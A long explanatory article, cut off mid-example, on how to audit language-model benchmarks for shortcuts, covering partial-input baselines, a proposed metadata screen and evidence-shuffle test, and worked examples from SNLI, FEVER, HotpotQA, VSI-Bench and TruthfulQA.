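# What an audit of benchmark shortcuts should report

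## Benchmark shortcuts and the proposal for layered audits

A benchmark for language models is a set of test items with known answers. A benchmark shortcut is a pattern in those items that leads a model to the right answer even if it lacks the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. One item in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a test of whether one sentence follows from another, has the premise "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping". The correct label is *contradiction*, and all five people who labelled the pair chose it. The item is among the randomly chosen examples in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015).

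A model can label some SNLI items correctly without seeing the premise. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) counted how often particular words in SNLI hypotheses appeared with each label. When a hypothesis contained "sleeping", the label was contradiction 88% of the time. A random guess would be right about a third of the time, because the corpus has three labels in nearly equal shares. The pattern arises because SNLI's premises are photo captions, many of which describe someone doing something. A crowd worker asked to write a false description can do so quickly by writing that the person is sleeping.

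The item itself is labelled correctly, since a careful person who read both sentences would choose the same label. But too many contradictions in the collection look alike. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) argues that such traces of the writing process, known as annotation artefacts, skew the sample without making any single example incorrect.

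An *item* is one test case with its label. Its *evidence* is the part a model should use, which is the premise here and a passage or an image elsewhere. The *query* is the rest of the item, such as a hypothesis, a question or a claim. A *reader* is the model that predicts the label from the query and evidence during an audit, and it need not be the model whose leaderboard score people care about. A *weak label* is one that a rule or heuristic produced without a human judging the individual item. Weak labels take little effort to produce, but if the rule ignores the evidence, the evidence won't help a reader predict the label.

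### How partial-input baselines became the usual check

Researchers usually look for shortcuts by hiding part of each item from a model and measuring how well it still scores. They call such a model a partial-input baseline. An early example comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a photograph. Antol and colleagues' *VQA* (2015) introduced a dataset for this task and reported results for models that saw only the question. The best of these scored 50.39% on open-ended questions, compared with 57.75% for the same design with the image added and 29.66% for always answering "yes". People who answered without the image scored 40.81%, on a slightly different test split. The model presumably beat them because it had learned which answers the dataset favours.

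*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed how strong those preferences were. On questions that begin "Do you see a", answering "yes" without looking at the image scored 87%. The people who wrote the questions could see the images, so they rarely asked about a clock tower, for example, unless the picture contained one. Wherever they could, Goyal and colleagues paired each question with a second, similar image for which the answer was different. A question-only model cannot get both right. Its accuracy fell from 48.21% on the old test items to 41.40% on the balanced ones. The best image-using model fell from 60.36% to 54.22%, which suggests that it had also been relying on the wording of the questions. By the time of *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018), new datasets in the field often came with "blind"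 question-only models.

In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues applied the same check to SNLI. They trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. They traced some of the clues to the instructions given to crowd workers. The instructions gave one example, a caption about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as a true description and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as one that might be true. Workers then wrote similar hypotheses, using generic nouns for entailment (the label for a hypothesis that must be true) and purpose clauses for neutral (the label for one that may or may not be true).

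Poliak and colleagues got 69.0% on SNLI with a different hypothesis-only model, and also ran it on nine other inference datasets. It beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On one of those six, a dataset about semantic roles, it also beat the best published result for models that read both premise and hypothesis. It did no better than the baseline on the other four. They asked anyone who presents a new inference model to compare it with a version that sees only hypotheses.

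Results for reading comprehension were similarly uneven. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) found that models given the passage but not the question scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a collection of small synthetic puzzles. Two other datasets, SQuAD and CNN, were harder to solve from partial input. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of methods for finding weaknesses in inference data and models, treated partial baselines as a separate category.

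Partial-input baselines have stayed in use longer than the models they were first built with. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) applied the method to hypotheses written by language models instead of crowd workers. A classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 0.72 on SNLI and 0.88 on GPT-4's hypotheses, so the change of writer had not removed the clues to the label. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the method to benchmarks in which a model must identify where an AI agent went wrong. However, *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) showed that a low score from such a baseline does not prove that the data are free of exploitable patterns.

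### The datasets

In May 2026, Kan Shao proposed a wider audit in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence* and tried it on SNLI, the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and two altered versions of the question-answering dataset HotpotQA. The three original datasets differ in what counts as evidence and in how people arrived at the labels.

| Dataset | Query | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
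| SNLI | A hypothesis | A premise, usually a photo caption | Entailment, neutral or contradiction |
| FEVER | A claim | Sentences from Wikipedia | Supported, refuted or not enough information |
| HotpotQA (original) | A question | Two Wikipedia paragraphs, often among distractors | A short text answer, or yes/no |

To create SNLI, about 2,500 workers read photo captions without seeing the photos and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels, which is why the wording of the hypotheses carries so much information about the label. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set, four more people then independently chose a label. Counting the original writer's label as a fifth vote, any label with at least three votes became the official one. It matched the writer's label in 91.2% of the validated pairs. In 2.0% of them no label got three votes, and Bowman and colleagues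 leave those pairs out of training and evaluation.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) separates writing claims from labelling them. Annotators first wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for instance by negating a claim or swapping one entity for another. Most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", so the team redesigned the interface to discourage that. Annotators who did not know the source sentence then labelled each of the 185,445 claims and recorded the sentences that supported or refuted it.

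FEVER records no evidence for claims labelled "not enough information", which make up a third of the test set. Anyone who wants to give a model evidence to read for those claims has to supply it. For their own training data, Thorne and colleagues tried two methods: taking a sentence from the Wikipedia page nearest to the claim, and taking a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia. The choice can determine what a model learns. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained a classifier on scientific claims, using a fixed placeholder for the missing evidence. The classifier recognised new placeholder items perfectly, but it scored zero on that label when the evidence was on topic but insufficient. The results of a FEVER audit that uses all three labels therefore depend partly on the text the auditor supplies.

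HotpotQA is the most demanding of the three to build. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HOTPOTQA*, showed crowd workers two paragraphs and asked them to write a question that needs both and to identify the sentences that justify the answer. One question is about the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the group's album came out. One paragraph identifies him as the singer Andrew Wood, and the other connects him with Malfunkshun, the answer. The dataset has 112,779 such questions. In the standard "distractor" setting, a system receives the two useful paragraphs mixed with eight others that a search program retrieved from Wikipedia.

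Shao's two versions of HotpotQA replace the crowd workers' answers with heuristic labels. The *synthetic* version is an artificial counterexample to audits based on metadata alone. The *reconstructed* version is a separate test case, in which the question accounted for most of the result. Results on either version are not findings about HotpotQA as Yang and colleagues released it. Although Shao writes about "weak-label benchmarks", these two versions are the only clear examples of weak labels in the set, because the original labels in SNLI and FEVER are human judgements.

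### What Shao asks

Shao asks whether changing the evidence changes an evaluation's outputs. The test covers the whole evaluation protocol, which consists of the items, their labels, the evidence supplied with them and the reader that processes it. If accuracy stays the same when every item receives another item's passage, the score doesn't measure how well the reader uses passages, no matter how relevant the original ones were.

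That is different from asking whether a dataset contains artefacts. A dataset can contain many artefacts and still be one where models benefit from reading the evidence. FEVER appears to be such a case. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers that saw only the claim solved part of it, and *judging by the cover*, a project page at the University of Utah, reports a clear signal in both FEVER and SNLI from six surface features that carry no information about truth. Yet Shao found that the results of four different transformer models on FEVER were strongly sensitive to evidence, and so uses it as a positive control, a case where the audit should detect dependence and does.

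The opposite combination is more worrying, because a check for clues can miss it. On synthetic HotpotQA, shuffling the evidence did not change accuracy at all, yet a predictor that saw only metadata reached a moderate 0.643 on Shao's Metadata Prior Dominance Score (MPDS), which compares its accuracy with that of the full system. From that score alone, an auditor might have concluded that the remaining accuracy came from reading the evidence.

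Shao also does not ask whether a given model relies on a heuristic. *Auditing Failure Attribution* explains that a successful partial-input baseline shows that a cue exists, but researchers usually need new examples that break the cue to find out whether a model uses it. Gururangan and colleagues had already partly tested this with existing data. They split the SNLI test set by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had been right, and ran three full inference models on both parts. The best model scored 93.4% where the classifier had succeeded and 72.7% where it had failed. A gap that large suggests heavy use of the cues, though the harder items may also be harder for other reasons.

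Shao's test looks only at what happens to the model's output, not at its internals, which makes it simple to run. But a null result could mean either that the protocol doesn't need the evidence or that the reader is too weak to use it. Shao's results on SNLI reversed with stronger readers.

### The four steps

The full set of results and settings that an auditor publishes is the *audit packet*. In Shao's proposal it has four parts:

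1. **Metadata schema.** The auditor lists the item attributes, such as question type or answer type, that a predictor may use.
2. **Metadata-only screen.** The auditor measures how well those attributes alone predict the labels, and reports the result as MPDS.
3. **Evidence shuffle.** The auditor gives each item another item's evidence, keeps its query and label fixed, and reports the average loss of accuracy as ΔEvi.
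4. **Stronger-reader reruns and input ablations.** The auditor repeats the shuffle with more capable readers, which Shao calls calibration, and also runs readers on only part of the item, such as the query alone.

The ablation in the last step is the partial-input baseline of 2018. Shao mainly adds the requirement that auditors report it alongside the other results, since each can mislead when reported alone.

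All of this comes from a short paper with a limited set of experiments. The paper is from the Hypothesis Testing Workshop, held on 11 July at ICML (2026), a machine-learning conference. The call for papers allowed four pages for short contributions and eight for long ones. The main results cover SNLI, FEVER and the two altered versions of HotpotQA, all based on datasets from 2015 and 2018. They show that a metadata screen and an evidence shuffle can disagree, but the experiments are too few to show how often this happens on the benchmarks developers use now.

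## The metadata schema and the metadata-only screen

The result of a metadata-only screen depends on which item attributes the auditor gives the predictor. In *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, Shao therefore asks auditors to state their metadata schema, but does not say what a schema should contain or list the fields used for the SNLI and FEVER results.

### What a schema has to state

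In an invented set of 40 claims, the evidence supports half and refutes the other half. An auditor records two fields for each claim: whether it is about a person or a place, and whether it contains a number.

| Claim is about | Contains a number | Supported | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | No | 9 | 1 |
| A person | Yes | 2 | 8 |
| A place | No | 1 | 9 |
| A place | Yes | 8 | 2 |

A predictor that sees only the person/place field does best by answering "supported" for people and "refuted" for places. It gets 22 of the 40 claims right, or 55%, barely better than guessing. The number field alone doesn't help, because claims with and without numbers both split ten to ten between the two labels. But a predictor that uses both fields can pick the more common label in each row, and gets 34 claims right, or 85%.

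The schema must therefore list every field and specify whether the predictor may combine them. Shao warns that hand-designed features can miss patterns that involve several fields at once. A plain logistic regression, which weights each field separately and adds the results, would miss the pattern in the table too.

Leaving out a field can matter even more for weak labels. In reconstructed HotpotQA, a rule assigns the labels based on the question type, the answer type and the number of supporting facts. An auditor whose schema contains all three could in principle reproduce the rule and predict every label. If the schema omitted the number of supporting facts, the same labels might look much less predictable.

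The auditor also needs to say how each field is computed, since a name like "negation" can cover many word lists. *Judging by the cover* used six fields to separate true from false answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions that pairs each question with one true and one false answer. The fields were the number of negation words, whether the answer opens with a negation, the amount of hedging, word count, average word length and vocabulary variety. A logistic regression on these fields classified 68.9% of the answers correctly without seeing the questions.

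When the team left out the negation count, accuracy fell to 62.5%. Leaving out the opening negation made no difference, presumably because the count already covered it. Leaving out both fields lowered accuracy to 58.2%. So removing fields one at a time can make a useful field look worthless if another field overlaps with it. Deleting only "no" from the negation list lowered accuracy to 63.4%. Adding 13 more words, such as "without" and "rarely", changed almost nothing.

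A model can access some fields at test time, while others exist only in the builders' records. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue*, built a benchmark of 3,000 conversations to test whether an evaluator can tell if a reply moves a distressed person in a harmful, neutral or productive direction. One of their classifiers used only construction fields, such as where the label came from and which family of templates the item belonged to. It scored 0.9946 on macro-F1, which averages performance across the labels and has a maximum of 1.

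An evaluator that reads only the conversation can't use those fields directly. But a classifier given only single words and word pairs from the conversations also scored above 0.92, so the way the team built the items had left traces in the text. The metadata result alone would not have shown whether a model could exploit the problem.

Han and colleagues then built a second benchmark, in which each of 500 contexts comes with a harmful, a neutral and a productive reply of similar length and style. The metadata classifier scored 0.4000 there on the simpler question of whether a reply was harmful. A classifier that always answers "not harmful" would get the same score, because a third of the replies are harmful. The construction fields therefore gave no measurable help on this benchmark.

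The auditor should say whether the list of metadata fields was final before any results came in. Someone who tries fifty fields and reports the most successful one is likely to find an apparent shortcut by luck. *Signal or Spurious Cue?* (2026) tests whether a survey respondent's country changes a language model's predictions of that person's answers. To avoid this problem, it selected its questions using development data and not the evaluation answers, keeping those for which country improved a simple statistical model's predictions by a set margin. An auditor can choose metadata fields in the same way and list the rejected ones.

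### From accuracy to MPDS

Shao's screen uses a *metadata-majority predictor*. It groups items with the same metadata, finds the most common label in each group, and gives that label to every new item in the group.

The auditor should count the labels on one set of items and measure accuracy on another. The 85% in the invented example comes from counting and scoring on the same 40 claims, which overstates the predictor's accuracy. If the schema also included each claim's exact length in characters, nearly every claim would form its own group. The predictor would then score close to 100% by memorising the answers, and would do much worse on new claims. The auditor also has to choose a default prediction for metadata combinations that don't appear in the counted items, and the most common label overall is a natural choice.

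MPDS divides this predictor's accuracy by that of the full system, which receives the query and the evidence:

MPDS = Acc_meta / Acc_full

If the full system scores 90% on the invented claims, MPDS is 0.55 / 0.90 = 0.61 with the person/place field alone and 0.85 / 0.90 = 0.94 with both fields. The benchmark and the full system are the same in both cases.

Shao points out that the ratio mixes up the strength of the metadata with the difficulty of the task. MPDS is 1.0 whether the metadata predictor and the full system both score 0.5 or both score 0.8. With two equally common labels, a score of 0.5 means that neither has learned anything, whereas 0.8 means that metadata alone can match a fairly good system. The ratio can also make useless metadata look informative. If the predictor only flips a coin on the same task and the full system scores 0.8, MPDS is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

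A chance-corrected form subtracts the accuracy expected from guessing, *c*, from both numbers:

Corrected MPDS = (Acc_meta − c) / (Acc_full − c)

The coin flip now correctly gets 0. Contrary to what Shao writes, this form only partly avoids the confusion with task difficulty. The ratio is 1 whenever the two accuracies are equal and above chance, so (0.8, 0.8) still gives 1.0, as does (0.5, 0.5) with three equally common labels. With two equally common labels, (0.5, 0.5) gives 0 / 0, which is undefined. An audit packet should therefore include Acc_meta, Acc_full and *c* themselves, whichever ratio the auditor prefers.

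The corrected value can depend heavily on *c*, as it does for synthetic HotpotQA. Shao reports an MPDS of 0.643 without the two accuracies behind it. Suppose the full system scored 1.0, so the metadata predictor scored 0.643. If chance is 0.5, the corrected value is 0.143 / 0.5 = 0.29. If the most common label covers 63.2% of the items and the auditor sets *c* to that share, the corrected value is 0.011 / 0.368 = 0.03. The metadata would then add almost nothing to always guessing that label.

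Shao keeps the simple ratio because the two forms "agree directionally". They may, but an auditor would hardly call 0.03 moderate. A true value that low would make the screen look even more reassuring on a dataset where shuffling the evidence made no difference.

The corrected form becomes unstable when the full system barely beats chance. In reconstructed HotpotQA, 578 of the 600 evaluation items have the same label, so always giving that label scores 96.3%. A model that saw only the question scored 97.5%, or 585 items. If the full system did equally well, the denominator would be seven items, and each additional item the metadata predictor got right would raise the corrected value by 0.14. If the full system scored below chance, the denominator would be negative and the result would mean very little.

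The numerator can also be negative. *Jamendo-MT-QA* (2026), a benchmark of questions that compare music tracks, tested the language model GPT-4o-mini with only each track's genre, speed and vocal gender. The model scored 12.9%, compared with 34.3% for random guessing and 65.6% when it was given written descriptions of the music. The simple ratio is 0.20 and the chance-corrected ratio is −0.68.

This is weaker evidence against a metadata shortcut than it looks, because the model scored 16.3% on the yes/no questions, where random guessing scored 44.0%. A model that always answered "yes" or "no" would normally score much higher, so this one probably often gave neither answer. A classifier trained on the three fields might still find a pattern that the prompted model did not use.

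Auditors also have to choose a chance rate. When the labels are unbalanced, guessing evenly among them gives a different value of *c* than always choosing the most common one. A question with a numerical answer may have no obvious chance rate.

### Training a predictor on the test set

The majority predictor is about the simplest an auditor could use. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, tried much stronger predictors on benchmarks that ask questions about images or videos, to find out how much a model could learn to answer from the text alone.

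Their method, the Test-set Stress-Test, divides the test set into five parts, called folds. A model trains on the questions and correct answers in four folds and then answers the questions in the fifth, without seeing any images. The process repeats with each fold held out in turn, so the model never trains on a question before answering it. Brown and colleagues use the test set because many of these benchmarks have no training set, and because a particular test set can have quirks that a fresh sample from the same source would lack.

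The test used two kinds of model. The first was Qwen2-7B, a language model fine-tuned on the questions and answer options. The second was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were hand-made features, such as how often a given object had been the correct answer in the training folds.

The forest trains in seconds on an ordinary processor and shows which features drive its predictions. On VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos, it predicted object sizes almost entirely from the average size of each kind of object. Dishwashers in the benchmark average 90.4 cm on their longest side, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size without the video.

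The revised version of the paper gives these scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | Qwen2-7B after training | Gain | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 | 43.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 56.1 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | – |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | – |

The gains are calculated from unrounded scores. On multiple-choice questions, the language model's score is the average probability it gives to the correct option, while the forest's score is ordinary accuracy, so the last column is only roughly comparable with the others.

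VSI-Bench and CV-Bench (a test of counting, depth and spatial relations in images) build their questions from templates, which may explain why there was more to learn from them. Over half the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". In CV-Bench, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them.

The language model gained little from training on MMMU, a benchmark that draws heavily on academic knowledge. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, probably because it already knew many of the answers. A small gain from training therefore does not show that a benchmark requires the image.

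The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave much higher figures. Qwen2-7B rose from 25.0 to 56.4 on VSI-Bench and from 40.1 to 73.4 on CV-Bench, and the forest scored 43.5 and 75.5. The forest's result on VSI-Bench has hardly changed since, but its result on CV-Bench has dropped by 19.4 points, which Brown and colleagues do not explain.

The revised version does exclude a kind of feature that can inflate such scores. Suppose a question asks whether a chair or a lamp is closer, and the correct answer is the chair. One excluded feature is how often "chair" was correct for that pair in the training folds. The frequencies come only from the training folds, but the program needs the held-out answer to choose which one to look up. The first version's assurance that all statistics came from the training folds would not rule out this leak. Brown and colleagues suggest checking for it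 by shuffling the answers in the held-out fold and confirming that none of that fold's feature values change.

The way the auditor forms the folds can also affect the score. Several questions in VSI-Bench can be about the same scene, so with random folds a predictor can use what it learned about a scene from one question to answer another. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a scene together, the forest's score fell from 43.0 to 38.8. A simple baseline that uses answer frequencies scores 34.0, so the forest lost nearly half of its advantage over that baseline. The language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

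The scoring rule also affected the gain. Before training, the language model often started its CV-Bench answers with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave those answers the credit expected from guessing. Counting them as wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 to 18.4 points.

The choice of predictor also affects which questions look suspicious. In one comparison, the language model selected 200 VSI-Bench questions for removal and the forest selected 1,000, but only 68 were on both lists. Part of the difference may come from the ranking, since the forest ranked questions by score and the language model ranked them by how much training had improved its score.

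On TruthfulQA, the score also depends on the predictor. The six-field regression scored 68.9%, whereas *judging by the cover* cites a fine-tuned language model that reached 83% from the answer options alone. A low score on a metadata screen therefore applies only to the features, predictor and fitting data used, and readers need to know all three to judge how much it rules out.

### Acting on a screen

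A high screen score shows that labels and metadata are associated. Shao used two further tests to see whether this association has consequences. The first, a *metadata flip*, changes a metadata field but not the evidence. On a synthetic task modelled on Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, flipping the answer type changed every held-out label. The effect was weaker on HotpotQA, where one label is so common that most flips don't change it.

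The second test changed the mix of answer types between training and testing. Performance collapsed completely on the synthetic Natural Questions task. It also fell on SNLI and both versions of HotpotQA, and Shao links the declines on these datasets to the metadata. The paper does not give the size of any of the drops, so the results show only the direction of the effect.

A flip can also test whether a trained model follows a field. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned language models on multiple-choice questions in which the text "(Reward: 5)" always stood next to the correct option. They then moved the text to a wrong option. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the models chose that wrong option 97–100% of the time, compared with 12–16% for models trained without the text. Replacing "Reward" with a made-up word, "Florp", produced the same dependence.

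When Jia and Wu removed the text, the models still averaged 72–78% accuracy. An auditor who tested them only without the field would have missed how heavily they relied on it. Jia and Wu recommend reporting accuracy without the field, accuracy when the field is misleading, and how often the model follows it. These tests need a field the model can see, which is another reason for the schema to record visibility.

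Deleting the items that reveal a shortcut may not fix the benchmark. Shao tried this on synthetic HotpotQA by removing the largest group of items that the screen had marked as high-risk, and the gap between performance on familiar and shifted data widened. Shao concludes that deleting items is not enough once the shortcut is part of how the benchmark works. That makes sense for labels that come from a rule, because the same rule also labeled the remaining items. But this is a single result on an artificial dataset, and Shao does not report how much the gap widened.

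Other researchers remove items gradually and rerun the screen as they go, because each deletion changes which of the remaining items are predictable. Brown and colleagues' Iterative Bias Pruning removes a batch of the most predictable questions, retrains the predictor on the rest, and repeats. They then measure how much better a video model does with the video than without it, and compare that gap with the gap after deleting the same number of questions at random.

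For one fine-tuned model, this advantage was 12.4 points on the full VSI-Bench. Removing 54% of the questions by iterative pruning within each question type raised it to between 14.1 and 14.7, while random deletion left it at 12.2 to 12.4. Hand-written filters that removed the same share raised it more, to 16.7. Brown and colleagues released the hand-filtered set as VSI-Bench-Debiased. An earlier version of the paper had described that set as the product of the automatic procedure.

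Another run of the automatic procedure ranked multiple-choice and numerical questions separately and removed 19.5% of the benchmark. The forest was worse at predicting answers to the remaining questions, but the advantage from seeing the video stayed at 12.4 points. A lower screen score after pruning is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark has improved, because pruning removes the items that raise the score.

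The hand-written filters also changed what the benchmark covers. They removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues did not rerun their stress test on the filtered set.

*Judging by the cover* applies a similar loop to TruthfulQA. The loop removes the question whose true and false answers differ most in the ways that the six-field classifier exploits, refits the classifier, and repeats until the classifier's AUC falls below a target. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. The loop then restores any question that can return without pushing the AUC above the target. The final set, TruthfulQA-476, keeps 476 of the 790 questions and lowers the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528.

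Refitting made a large difference. When the team ranked the questions once and removed them in that fixed order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. AFLite, an older filtering method that uses a language model's numerical representations of the answers, left an AUC of 0.603 at the same number of questions. But this comparison favours the team's program, because it was designed to lower this score.

A separate test gives better evidence that the pruning helped. The team had a language model write 131 new questions whose false answers imitated the style of TruthfulQA's true answers, which are longer and use negations and hedges. They trained nine classifiers on the full TruthfulQA and again on the pruned set. Five of the nine did significantly better on the new questions after training on the pruned set. One based on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still below chance. On 131 other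 questions, written without regard to style, none of the nine changed significantly.

Pruning has a drawback here too. TruthfulQA-476 keeps only one of the ten questions about politics and three of the sixteen about nutrition. Because the benchmark is about misconceptions, "no" is often the right way to begin a true answer, so some of what the program removes as a stylistic clue is part of the subject.

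Builders can avoid some of these losses by designing the items differently from the start. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) studies legal exam questions that models can solve from the answer options alone, and the only approach it finds to work is a design of this kind. Its example is LEXam, a set of law exam questions with 1,655 four-choice items. The options in all of these items only point to numbered statements in the question, as in "ii and iii", so they contain no legal claim that a model could judge without the question.

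## Shuffling evidence between items

The evidence shuffle swaps evidence between items and checks whether accuracy falls. This directly tests whether the evidence affects the score, which a metadata screen can't show.

*Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence* defines the test by comparing two accuracies. An auditor can run it in six steps:

1. Choose a reader, train it on the original items if it needs training, and leave it unchanged from then on.
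2. Run the reader on the test items with their own evidence. Its accuracy is Acc_full.
3. Give each item the evidence of another item, chosen at random, and keep its query and label.
4. Run the same reader again and record its accuracy.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random pairings. The mean of these accuracies is Acc_shuf.
6. Subtract one from the other: ΔEvi = Acc_full − Acc_shuf.

The null hypothesis is Acc_full = Acc_shuf, which means that ΔEvi is zero.

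Four invented items are enough to run the test by hand. Each query is a claim about the price of a museum ticket, and the evidence is the museum's actual price. The reader compares the two numbers and answers "true" or "false".

| Claim | Own price | Label | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 | Shuffle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum A costs less than €10 | €6 | True | €25, wrong | €12, wrong | €8, right |
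| Museum B costs less than €20 | €25 | False | €12, wrong | €8, wrong | €6, wrong |
| Museum C costs less than €15 | €12 | True | €8, right | €6, right | €25, wrong |
| Museum D costs less than €7 | €8 | False | €6, wrong | €25, right | €12, right |
| Accuracy | 1.00 | | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Acc_shuf is the mean of the last three accuracies, 0.417, so ΔEvi is 1.00 − 0.417 = 0.583. A reader that always answers "true" scores 0.50 with every pairing, so its ΔEvi is zero.

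The labels stay fixed even when the new evidence makes a different answer correct. With a price of €25, "false" is the right answer to the claim about Museum A, but the test counts it as an error. A reader that uses its evidence perfectly can therefore score below chance after a shuffle, as this one does in shuffle 1.

The null hypothesis also concerns accuracy rather than individual answers. Suppose a shuffle changes a reader's answers to 20 of 100 items, making ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. ΔEvi is zero, although the evidence affected a fifth of the answers. An auditor can show this effect by also reporting how many answers changed.

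### The perceptual score

Researchers who study models with several kinds of input, such as text and images, already used nearly the same calculation. *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) shuffles one kind of input to a trained model across the test set, measures how much accuracy falls for each item, averages over the items, and divides by a normalising constant. The average fall equals ΔEvi, except that the random shuffle can occasionally give an item its own input back.

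They propose two constants. One is the room for improvement over the majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer in the training set. The other is the model's own accuracy:

Task-normalised score = ΔEvi / (1 − Acc_majority)

Model-normalised score = ΔEvi / Acc_full

The model-normalised score is thus the share of a model's accuracy that is lost in the shuffle. In the museum example it is also 0.583, because Acc_full is 1.

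The choice of constant can change which model appears to depend more on its evidence. Gat and colleagues shuffled the images in VQAv2, the balanced visual question-answering dataset, where the majority baseline scores 31.42%. All values below are percentages.

| Model | Acc_full | Acc_shuf | ΔEvi | Task-normalised | Model-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 68.97 | 36.46 | 32.51 | 47.40 | 47.16 |
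| LMH | 54.33 | 27.90 | 26.43 | 38.54 | 48.64 |

LXMERT loses more points, but LMH loses a slightly larger share of its accuracy. An audit packet that gives both accuracies lets other people calculate either the point loss or the relative loss.

Reporting both accuracies also lets readers catch mistakes. On VQA-CP, a version of the VQA dataset whose common answers differ between training and testing, a model called CSS scored 83.11% on yes/no questions with the right images and 82.52% with shuffled ones. The loss is 0.59 points, or 0.71% of the model's accuracy with the right images. The paper lists 0.71 as the task-normalised score and 3.16 as the model-normalised one, which doesn't fit its own formula.

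CSS was the most accurate model on VQA-CP, so such a small loss was surprising. Gat and colleagues traced it to the extra training examples that CSS generates, which happened to even out the "yes" and "no" answers. They then trained LMH on examples with the same answers as those CSS generates, but with unaltered images and questions. LMH's accuracy rose from 52.23% to 57.54%, close to CSS's 57.89%. Most of CSS's improvement over LMH had therefore come from the change in answer frequencies.

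Shuffling has an advantage over blanking out the input because the model still receives evidence that looks normal. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses it for this reason on questions about videos with sound. Shuffling preserves the overall mix of videos but breaks their connection to the questions. Shuffling the video lowered accuracy much more than shuffling the audio, even on questions meant to need both.

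### Direct coupling, latent coupling and evidence sensitivity

Shao plots ΔEvi against MPDS, the metadata score from the previous step of the audit, and names three regions of the resulting map. An artificial task illustrates each region.

In *direct coupling*, MPDS is high and ΔEvi is near zero. Shao's synthetic task in the style of Natural Questions has an MPDS of 1.0 and a ΔEvi of 0. Metadata alone predicts the labels as well as the full system does, and changing the evidence makes no difference. A metadata screen alone would have caught this problem.

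In *latent coupling*, ΔEvi is again near zero but MPDS is only moderate. The example is synthetic HotpotQA (MPDS 0.643, ΔEvi 0), for which Shao puts the chance-corrected MPDS at 0.03. The full system does much better than the metadata predictor and doesn't need the right evidence, so it probably gets the answers from the query or from combinations of fields that the predictor missed.

*Evidence-sensitive* tasks have a clearly positive ΔEvi. For the synthetic task modelled on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, it is 0.808.

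Latent coupling is the main reason to run a shuffle as well as a screen, but Shao found no natural benchmark in that region of the map. The only example is one Shao built on purpose, which proves that latent coupling is possible but not that it occurs in practice. The map also has no numerical boundaries, so two auditors could disagree about whether an MPDS of 0.75 is moderate or high. It also has no separate name for a benchmark where both statistics are high, which can happen when a reader uses the evidence even though metadata would have been enough.

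A natural benchmark can come close to direct coupling. In SocialIQ, a model judges whether an answer to a question about a video is correct. When Gat and colleagues shuffled the videos, the accuracy of the original baseline model fell only from 64.84% to 63.79%. An off-the-shelf sentiment classifier given only the answers scored 66.7%, because correct answers tend to be positive in tone. Treating sentiment as metadata gives an MPDS of 66.7 / 64.84 = 1.03 and a ΔEvi of about 0.01.

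### What a positive ΔEvi proves

A positive ΔEvi shows that the reader does better with the original evidence than with other evidence, but not that it understood the original. Shao acknowledges that the test measures how sensitive the reader is to which evidence it gets, not how well it reasons.

FEVER, Shao's positive control, shows the difference. Its ΔEvi was between 0.63 and 0.68 with transformer readers, but in every shuffle the reader abstained on 1,980 to 1,994 of the 2,000 items. It may have abstained simply because the claim and the evidence were about different things.

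An invented reader shows how far this can go. Suppose that a test has 300 claims, divided equally between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". The builders had no evidence for claims with the last label, so they gave each of them a random Wikipedia sentence. The reader follows two rules:

- If the claim and the evidence have no name in common, answer "not enough information".
- Otherwise, answer "refuted" if the claim contains "not", and "supported" if it doesn't.

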